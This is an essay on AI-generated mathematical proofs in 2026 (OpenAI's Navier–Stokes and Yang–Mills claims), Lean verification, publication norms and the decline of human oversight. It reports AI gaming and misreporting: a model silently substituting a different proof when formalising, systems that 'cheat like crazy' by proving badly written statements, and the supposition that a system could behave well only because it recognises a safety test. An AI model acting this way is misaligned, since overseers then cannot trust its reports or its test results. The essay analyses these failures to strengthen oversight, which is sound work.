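On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes proof came out, Tao (2026) posted the letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on his blog. It grew out of a week of discussion among Fields Medalists. The text lists 25 signatories, though Hindustan Times reported 24 and El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reported 27. One is Curtis McMullen, who found the new proof of the fixed-point step in Thurston's Haken theorem. Five days later, more than 7,200 people had signed, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

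The medallists describe famous problems as lighthouses. Solving one used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. A solution was therefore good evidence that understanding had improved. It is much weaker evidence when a company solves the problem to show how strong its model is. A rushed announcement also leaves no time to pick out the new methods or cite earlier work. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They want companies and mathematicians to act urgently, but they propose no rules, such as a waiting period, a list of problems to leave alone or a minimum standard for write-ups.

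Tao put the point more strongly in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its 722 papers. According to The Indian Express, he said that if people keep pushing blindly for nothing but more solved problems, the long-run effect on the subject is now "actively harmful". He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final answer, and that people stop exploring other routes once a machine has solved the problem. Still, he has spent years encouraging mathematicians to use AI.

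A childhood memory of Timothy Gowers supports the part about failed attempts. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes and looked at the gaps between them, then at the gaps between the gaps:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- second differences: 12, 18, 24
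- third differences: 6, 6

He found that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you always reach a row that repeats the number 1 × 2 × … × n. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand differences much better when he later studied them at school.

Gowers did not know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So somebody who has not seen the solution can still learn from a solved problem, and teachers rely on this whenever they set an exercise. But an existing proof removes the chance to be first, and a professional, unlike an 11-year-old, will know that the proof exists.

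Gowers did not sign, because he thinks the medallists described only one kind of mathematician. Some mathematicians work on problems in order to understand, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do that. He agrees that there is a crisis, but worries that the community will split into bitter camps.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects more of the letter. In his reply for Proofs and Prompts, he argues that expertise has always been selective and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested, so a stock of machine-checked proofs gives them more tools. He compares the famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great challenge with large rewards, and says nobody minds that satellites now solve it for anyone. The comparison works for people who only want to use a result, as a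 sailor only wants to know where the ship is. Somebody who wants to know why fluids can break down gets much less from 166 pages that experts struggle to follow.

### Nine advisers and one forbidden subject

OpenAI responded to the criticism by helping to set up an advisory group of nine mathematicians, which it announced on 21 September. The group is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its members include Gowers; Martin Hairer, who signed the letter; Melanie Matchett Wood, who had studied the unit-distance proof; and the physicist Edward Witten. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that the members will assess new results and advise on how to publish them. They take no money from OpenAI and can criticise it in public, but they do not advise the company on how quickly to advance its own mathematical research.

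That exclusion covers most of what the medallists had complained about. The members can still raise the subject, and they did so when they asked companies to stop trying advanced problems on private models, but OpenAI carried on. El Comercio quotes Hairer's warning that mathematicians would be very naive to think the labs would not twist their words for public relations.

The group can do more about how OpenAI publishes, because the company has less to lose there. But even a careful release can leave readers with nobody to ask for help. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) looks at ten solutions that OpenAI published in August. The company supplied machine-checked proofs and manuscripts prepared with human help, and it did not claim human authorship. This followed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical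 Union endorses. Under the declaration, commercial developers should meet the standards expected of academic research, according to a summary from the University of Edinburgh. But the manuscripts named nobody, so a reader who got stuck could not write to a co-author or even to the people who had helped with the writing.

A company could fix this without its rivals' agreement by naming, for each result, one person who understands it and will answer questions. The rule would also slow releases, because OpenAI would have needed people who understood 372 families of results before it could publish them all in one evening. This is about as close as a developer could come to what Thurston did, since he published slowly but people could ask him questions.

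### A proof for five readers

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It claimed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a thin needle needs to turn round, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. It released what the AI had written for both of these, but not for the third result, which concerned another Millennium Prize Problem.

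Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but physicists get them by approximation, and mathematicians did not know whether an exact version of the theory exists. One way to build it is to replace space and time with a grid of points inside a finite box, where the theory is well defined, then shrink the grid spacing to zero and let the box grow without limit. Solving the prize problem requires proving that the exact theory exists and that it has no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. The announcement was so vague that some readers wondered whether the proof covered all of space or only a finite box, which would make it a much weaker theorem.

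| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 September | OpenAI's models finish a written proof |
| 16 October | They finish a machine-checked version |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the result and gives the proof to five physicists |
| 10 November | The physicists say they are satisfied and publish the machine-checked version |

The written proof is 1,147 pages long. David Gross leads the committee of five, and Arthur Jaffe is a member. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, they said that before releasing the proof they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

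Few people outside the committee thought this a good reason. Many mathematicians at a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October said that secrecy makes errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. The advisory group called for the details to come out immediately. Witten and Jaffe, who together wrote the official description of the prize problem, were therefore in groups that took opposite positions.

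In 1993 Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that Thurston's claim to the Haken theorem blocked other people's work because he had not published a full proof. Now Jaffe was on a committee that was withholding a full proof. In his defence, he and Quinn had cared most about whether others could rely on a result, and the committee was trying to make sure they could. But they had also complained about what happens to a subject between the claim and the proof, and OpenAI had created that gap by making its announcement first. If it had stayed silent until 10 November, nobody would have had to decide what to do about a theorem whose proof they could not see.

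The mathematician David Bessis once caused the same problem on a smaller scale. He says in *The fall of the theorem economy* that he never wrote down his best theorem. He had already left academia for a start-up, so he put the result in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk and hoped that some bright young mathematician would work it out properly. He later saw that claiming the result, even in one line, had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

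The committee approved the result after its members checked that the machine-checked version, about a million lines of code, states the right problem. This gave them the certainty they wanted, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported in mid-November that the 1,147 pages were still secret and that nobody had explained why. The code may also be a poor substitute for the missing pages. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found in October that the machine-checked Navier–Stokes proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper.

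Thurston was at least willing to explain the Haken proof to anyone who asked, but nobody can explain a proof that only five people have seen and none of them fully understands.

The 1,147-page proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The people who need it most are those hoping to prove the mass gap, which Witten guesses is still far off. Witten saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle. He believes that mathematicians would have finished it by the 1990s "if there had been ten Balabans", but that many people never took it up. Thurston would probably have recognised the problem, since he thought the difficulty of his own papers had kept people out of foliations.

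### Why not publish everything at once?

OpenAI released the October papers immediately and withdrew three of them the next day, after a sign error in one turned out to undermine two others that depended on it. Outsiders could not look for errors in the Yang–Mills proof at all.

But somebody has to read what a company releases. OpenAI had machine-checked the main results of only 300 of the remaining 719 papers, about 42%. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that it is wrong to burden researchers with large numbers of unverified proofs and expect them to check them without pay. Her complaint is about presentation. A company can put unfinished material in an archive, label what nobody has checked, and keep its press releases for results that somebody can explain. Albert Schwarz suggested similar labels for unfinished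 human proofs in 1994.

### If one developer waits

The medallists' concern also applies to the earlier decision to attack a problem. A developer can readily answer that somebody else will do it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it tried the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released their own work on related equations just hours before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge was also working on Yang–Mills with Ethan Sussman. The two had been posting drafts in public and said they had an existence proof too, in tens of thousands of pages that nobody had checked.

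Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of solving some problem within a year. If all three try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. If one leaves the problem alone, the chance falls only to 75%, so that developer gives up the publicity and the people working on the problem gain very little.

An agreement among all three would work much better, but it would have to include newcomers. On 11 October, for example, eight Chinese institutions launched an alliance that hopes to unite more than 1,000 scientists to work on AI for mathematics. Thurston could hold back theorems to some effect because hardly anyone else could prove them.

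Rivalry is a weaker excuse for publishing badly. A company that wants to be first could deposit a dated, sealed copy of its proof with the Institute for Advanced Study, spend two months writing it up, and then release the announcement, the proof and the explanation together. If a rival published in the meantime, the company would lose some headlines, but the sealed copy would show who had finished first.

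Waiting can also do harm. The Hindustan Times article on the letter argues that it is hard to see how extra knowledge leaves humanity worse off, and that if AI starts curing cancers, few people will care how. This is a strong argument for releasing a cure, but in pure mathematics its strength depends on the result. The Exponential Time Hypothesis matters in computational biology and database management, so if its disproof leads to faster algorithms, a delay of months could be harmful. The Yang–Mills proof, which OpenAI held back, is less urgent because Witten thinks it is unlikely to change how physicists work.

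Even then, outside researchers lose time while a company keeps quiet. OpenAI had a written Yang–Mills proof for 47 days before announcing it, and during that time anyone outside the company who was working on the same question was trying to prove something a machine had already proved. A doctoral student would probably prefer to hear the bad news in the first week, so I would not want the sealed copy to stay sealed for long, and two months already seems generous.

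### Paying for definitions

Universities, journals and funders can change what they reward without waiting for any AI company. Bessis, writing before the September proof, thinks they should have done so long ago. In his view, mathematicians create value by finding new concepts, but only theorems get them jobs. This worked well enough when proving a big conjecture usually required a useful new idea, because the theorem was evidence of the idea. An AI system can now prove such a theorem without producing an idea that people can use.

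He uses his own career as one example. He became known for solving a classical problem in his field, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. He thinks his better work was two definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. One of them made the solution possible, and the language he had introduced was later used in a 700-page book.

Bessis also describes a company taking the credit and leaving the rest of the work undone. Volunteers had spent years translating Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions into Lean. The start-up Math Inc drew on their work, went quiet, and then announced that it had finished. Nobody had audited its 200,000 lines of code, and somebody still had to turn them into general, reusable mathematics, which Alex Kontorovich calls "canonization" and considers extremely difficult. But Math Inc had already claimed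 the first formalisation, and there was no comparable reward for doing the rest. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proofs, advised young people to choose "less shiny projects that are less likely to be destroyed". Thurston remembered people giving similar advice about foliations.

Collas, who works at Kyoto University, calls theorems the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product. Machines can increasingly check that a proof is correct, which is the part of the work that takes less effort. Reading the proof, connecting it to other work, repairing it and teaching it take more effort, and nobody pays for that directly. AI companies still benefit from it, because their models learn from mathematics that people have already digested. Collas reports that some companies found the published literature insufficient and paid mathematicians to write new explanations for their models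 to learn from.

They could also pay human readers. On the assumptions used earlier, absorbing the October papers might take 93 working years. At an assumed $100,000 a year, that would cost $9.3 million, which is within NPR's estimate of the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof. The money would have to go through an independent body, such as a research council, because readers paid directly would have a reason to judge their sponsor's proofs leniently.

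Credit for this kind of work would also weaken the effect that Bessis noticed with his slide. If journals and hiring committees treated the first readable proof of a theorem as a new result, a student could build a career on a problem that a machine had already solved. Will Sawin's simplification of the unit-distance proof would be an obvious candidate for such credit. No useful result would have to be delayed, and it would not matter which company had published first.

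Explanations are hard to judge. Bessis admits that counting theorems has helped to protect mathematics from favouritism, because a committee can argue about whether an explanation is good but not about whether somebody proved the conjecture. Collas cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. If committees counted explanations, people would soon submit a great many, some of them written by AI systems. It would be safer to reward explanations that others have demonstrably used in courses or later papers, but finding that out takes years, which is too long for a postdoc applying for jobs this winter.

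One department can't easily go first either. If it trains students to explain and simplify while everyone else hires for theorems, its students will struggle to find jobs elsewhere. Thurston could speak freely about this because, as he wrote on MathOverflow two years before his death, he had "no cause to fear how I will be judged". The twenty-five Fields medallists are in the same position, and M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, was disappointed that they had not used it. In his response for Proofs and Prompts, he pointed out that mathematicians had spent decades rewarding output and were now blaming machines for being good at it. He thought the medallists, acting together, could have pushed universities to change what they reward.

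## If a machine has checked the proof, what must people still understand?

Paying people to explain AI proofs makes sense only if they still have something to do after a computer has checked the proof. In 1994 Thurston thought people did nearly all the checking that mattered. As a graduate student he had been suspicious when mathematicians quoted theorems that nobody seemed to have written down. But when he asked, people would either give him a proof or send him to somebody who could. Some published theorems were false, but people in the field generally knew it. He came to believe that mathematics is reliable because people think carefully and critically about ideas. In his view they are not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, but quite good at sensing where it is weak.

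This is partly why Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant", but he also had practical reasons. He had written enough software to know that large programs always seem to have bugs. He also thought that putting mathematics into a form a computer could check would require a huge number of decisions about definitions, all of which had to fit together. Mathematicians would have to rewrite every old paper they relied on and spend much of their time on "international standards commissions".

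Thurston was probably only partly right that people had believed Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem and only wanted to understand it better. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* reports that confidence in the proof grew gradually and became almost universal after a simpler proof appeared, which also relied on a computer. A second computer calculation adds little understanding, so if it reassured people, some of them must have doubted the result.

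### Seventeen hours

Producing formal proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently, according to Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, in an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog. Around the same time, an AI model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle*. Anthropic's version of that proof is 13 million lines long, according to Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than 450 days to read it.

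The human process that Thurston trusted has become less reliable. Terence Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, using ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but readers still can't judge whether an argument works by its confident style. A Lean check does not depend on style, so it is much more relevant than Thurston expected.

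Some people now also use machine checking to claim credit for a theorem. Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his September results because the Lean check had not finished, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes Lean as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing an explanation of the proof. Mathematicians have long competed for credit, and using Lean this way encourages them to finish the formal proof, which nobody reads, before the explanation.

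### A true statement that nobody meant

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement of the theorem and a proof. A fairly small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic. If it accepts the file, and the author has not added extra assumptions or left gaps (which Lean users mark with the word "sorry"), the statement follows from the definitions. People must still check that the statement and the definitions express what the author meant.

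Bastounis and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong, slightly simplified here. Counting 0 as a natural number, suppose a textbook says:

> Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is correct, but no such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A careful reader would object at once. But Lean's usual command for "the smallest number in this set" gives 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the claim becomes 4 = 4. Lean accepts the file, and someone who saw only the certificate might believe that n exists.

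The same thing could happen with the Navier–Stokes problem. If its formal statement left out the condition that the external force is smooth, an AI system could prove in a few lines that the equations break down, and the proof could pass the checker without answering the original question.

Checking for such mistakes takes much less reading than checking a proof. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the October result on the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition of that function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so there is little room for rigging. For the ten solutions OpenAI had released in August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader can check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The Lean project's public leaderboard divides the work in the same way. Proposed problems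 get a careful review before they enter the benchmark, and software checks the solutions.

Short statements can depend on long definitions. Many people have used Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so an error in it would probably have surfaced by now. In a new subject, nobody has had time to find out whether the definitions work as intended. Thurston's worry about choosing definitions therefore still applies, even though machines can now write the proofs.

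### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis and colleagues examined whether a Lean certificate also shows that the accompanying paper is correct. They began with a school-level example, giving GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on factoring the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked Astra to translate the argument into Lean, it instead returned a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the original argument was false.

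This happens because the AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards the AI for keeping to the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

They then compared the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two places where they differ. One is Lemma 8.6, about functions on a torus. You know how fast an unknown function changes as you move in a fixed direction, and you want to recover the function. The direction has an irrational slope, √2 − 1, so a line that follows it never closes up. The paper writes the known function as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and divides each wave by

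(√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂.

This number is never zero except for the constant wave, which the lemma excludes, but it can be very small, and dividing by it then makes the wave much larger. The sum stays finite only if the waves shrink fast enough, which they do if the known function is smooth enough. To control m derivatives of the answer, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the known function. That leaves a sum of terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, the number of pairs at distance about d grows only like d, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/d², which is finite. The Lean code uses a different sum and needs m + 5 derivatives, so it proves a weaker lemma than the one stated in the paper.

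The other difference is in the proof that two solutions of the same fluid problem must agree. A key step limits how much the pressure can contribute near the edge of a large ball. The paper's limit depends only on the size of the difference between the two solutions, while the Lean code's limit also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Bastounis and colleagues traced this to a substantially different argument.

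They do not claim that the paper is wrong. The first discrepancy looks minor, because the functions involved can be differentiated as often as you like, and people who formalise their own proofs often settle for a slightly weaker lemma that is still sufficient. The second matters more. They checked only these two places in detail, so the number of other mismatches is unknown. From a preliminary look, they also expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's related paper on fluids without viscosity.

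Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is plausible, because the Lean version came from Astra, while a stronger internal model had found the original. If so, Lean has checked only one of the proofs, and people are trying to read the other. Scientific American's claim that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness" was therefore fair about the theorem but not about the paper.

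This makes the paper harder to learn from. A specialist who gets stuck on a page of an ordinary certified paper can assume she has missed something. A page of this paper may be wrong, so she could spend a week trying to understand a mistake. At the Royal Society meeting in October, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the best-known advocates of Lean, said the AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

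### The papers without certificates

More than half of the October papers had no complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. For the 42% with a complete Lean proof, Leech and colleagues found that as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

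The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error now carry notes about the gap, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Changes to fourteen other papers included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that an error had spread from one paper to others, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked papers first.

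Lean would have rejected an argument with that sign error. But an AI translating the proof into Lean might have corrected the sign without reporting it, as Astra corrected the factors of the cubic, and left the error in the readable paper.

Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a good record, but people can't have read most of them in a few days. Buzzard looked at thirty in number theory, his own area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. He expects the community to take a long time to accept the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, of the University of Connecticut, found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

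### If the specialists leave

These cases suggest a problem for oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people who know less than the systems do. In a survey taken before most of these papers appeared, about 70% of young mathematicians said they had become less likely to stay in the subject. The argument that their leaving would weaken oversight has four premises:

1. Somebody has to judge whether a formal statement says what people meant, whether a result matters and, when no machine has checked it, whether the argument is sound.
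2. Doing this well takes years of experience in the particular subject.
3. People with that experience will become scarcer.
4. Nothing else can replace them.

If all four are true, supervision will get weaker as the systems get stronger and produce more to supervise.

An episode from October 2025 is good evidence that these judgements take experience. OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, pointed out that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. A Lean check would not have caught the mistake, because the proofs could all have been correct. Catching it took someone who knew what the label meant and recognised the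 old results.

Judging importance is even harder to hand to a machine, though people have started to do so. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems had ranked highest. The ranking may be reasonable, but Buzzard's seven papers out of thirty suggest that specialists are choosier.

However, Buzzard's own remarks give a reason not to demand too much of people. He told Live Science that some human papers have twenty authors who each understand their own part, and that nobody understands the whole. Mathematicians have managed well enough with such papers. Oversight requires that each part of a proof have somebody who can answer for it, not that one person absorb the entire proof. In the Navier–Stokes case, nobody can say whether page 96 is right.

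Whether specialists will become scarce is much less certain. The survey recorded only expectations, and even if half of today's students left, a shortage of experienced people might not appear until the 2040s, because a mathematician who is 45 in 2026 can go on judging papers for another twenty years. Some of those who leave universities will also keep their expertise. Levent Alpöge went to Anthropic, and Jacob Tsimerman was about to join OpenAI's safety team. Both can still judge a proof, but these jobs place them at companies whose claims need judging. An outside body would therefore need its own specialists, and could run short of them well before the subject as a whole does.

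### Checkers with the same blind spot

The most serious objection to the argument is that AI systems will do the checking too, and they have already begun. Lean Pool, listed on the Lean package index Reservoir, collects formal proofs that do not fit into Mathlib. To grow faster, it replaces Mathlib's demanding human review with automatic tools and the judgement of language models, and it already holds 900,009 lines. OpenAI's August release describes its review status as "agent-reviewed".

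Bastounis and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence for AI checkers. They describe comparing the Navier–Stokes paper with its code as delicate and very time-consuming. When they asked Astra about the two suspect passages, it identified each mismatch and explained its source in a little over three minutes. But they had told it where to look and that they were worried about the translation. A fair test would give an AI system a hundred papers, each paired with a Lean file, with faults planted in half the pairs and no hint about which. It would count both the faults the system missed and the good pairs it rejected.

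In the spring of 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon found that much of the result was worthless. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly those parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. Newer models would probably do better, but people discovered the failure only because some of them knew algebraic geometry and Lean well enough to look.

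Adding AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that 30 of 300 formal statements are wrong, and that each checker misses one wrong statement in ten. If three checkers make unrelated mistakes, all three will miss a given error about one time in a thousand, so probably none of the 30 will get through. If they all miss the same errors, three will get through, just as with one checker. Systems trained on similar data may well miss the same errors. To find out whether they do, somebody has to check a sample of their work without relying on them.

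Bastounis and colleagues also have a theoretical objection. In their textbook example, it was easy to see that the number n does not exist. For more complicated equations, deciding whether such a number exists can be harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case, so no AI translator can always tell whether a definition makes sense. I think this is a weak argument that people are needed. Unless people can solve problems that no program can, they face the same limit, and few real papers depend on definitions this hard to settle. But it is a reason to distrust any claim that a checker never fails.

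The premise that nothing can replace specialists is therefore too strong. AI checkers could do most of the routine comparison, and far fewer people might be enough to supervise them by grading samples of their work. But mathematics would still need more than a handful of specialists, because a number theorist cannot tell whether a formal statement about fluids matches the intended claim. Each subject needs at least a few people who know it well and do not depend on the company being checked. Small subjects are the most at risk, since losing five people from a group of eight could leave nobody able to do the job, even if mathematics as a whole still had thousands of researchers.

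### Work with no Lean

Outside mathematics, people already rely on programs that nobody understands. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that anybody can train a neural network to beat a chess grandmaster or tell cats from dogs, but nobody can look at the network's numbers and explain how it does so. He thinks mathematicians may have to accept opaque proofs in the same way.

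The comparison works only where something else can catch mistakes. You don't need to understand a chess program to know that it won. Other work has no such test, or has one that comes too late to help:

| Task | What can check the result | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Lean | Whether it is the intended theorem, and whether it matters |
| Playing chess | The result of the game | Very little, if winning is the aim |
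| Telling cats from dogs | Photographs that people have labelled | Unusual pictures |
| Driving a car | Accident records, after many journeys | Rare situations, and who is responsible for a death |
| Choosing a patient's treatment | Trials on other patients | Whether this patient is like them |
| Designing a tax | Later statistics, which many other things affect | Nearly all of the reasoning |
| Deciding whether an AI system is safe to release | Tests for dangers that people have thought of | Dangers that nobody has thought of |

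Software falls in between. A machine can prove that a program does what its specification says, but people have to write the specification, and they can leave out a condition as easily as someone writing a Lean statement can.

The tasks near the bottom of the table depend most on people who can follow an argument and notice what is missing. If an AI system recommends a tax and gives forty pages of reasons, no program can certify that each step follows, because the steps depend on how people will behave. Nobody can test the recommendation by running the same year both with and without the tax, either. An economist has to read the reasons and decide whether to believe them.

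Tests can also mislead when the system being tested is good at passing them. Tao told Live Science that AI systems, given a goal, "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. In Lean, they usually cheat by proving a badly written statement, and a specialist can find the fault by reading a few lines. In a safety test, a system might behave well only because it has recognised the test, and its answers would look the same as a safe system's. To tell the two apart, people would have to understand something about why a system behaves as it does. Research on that question has fewer experienced specialists to lose than mathematics has.
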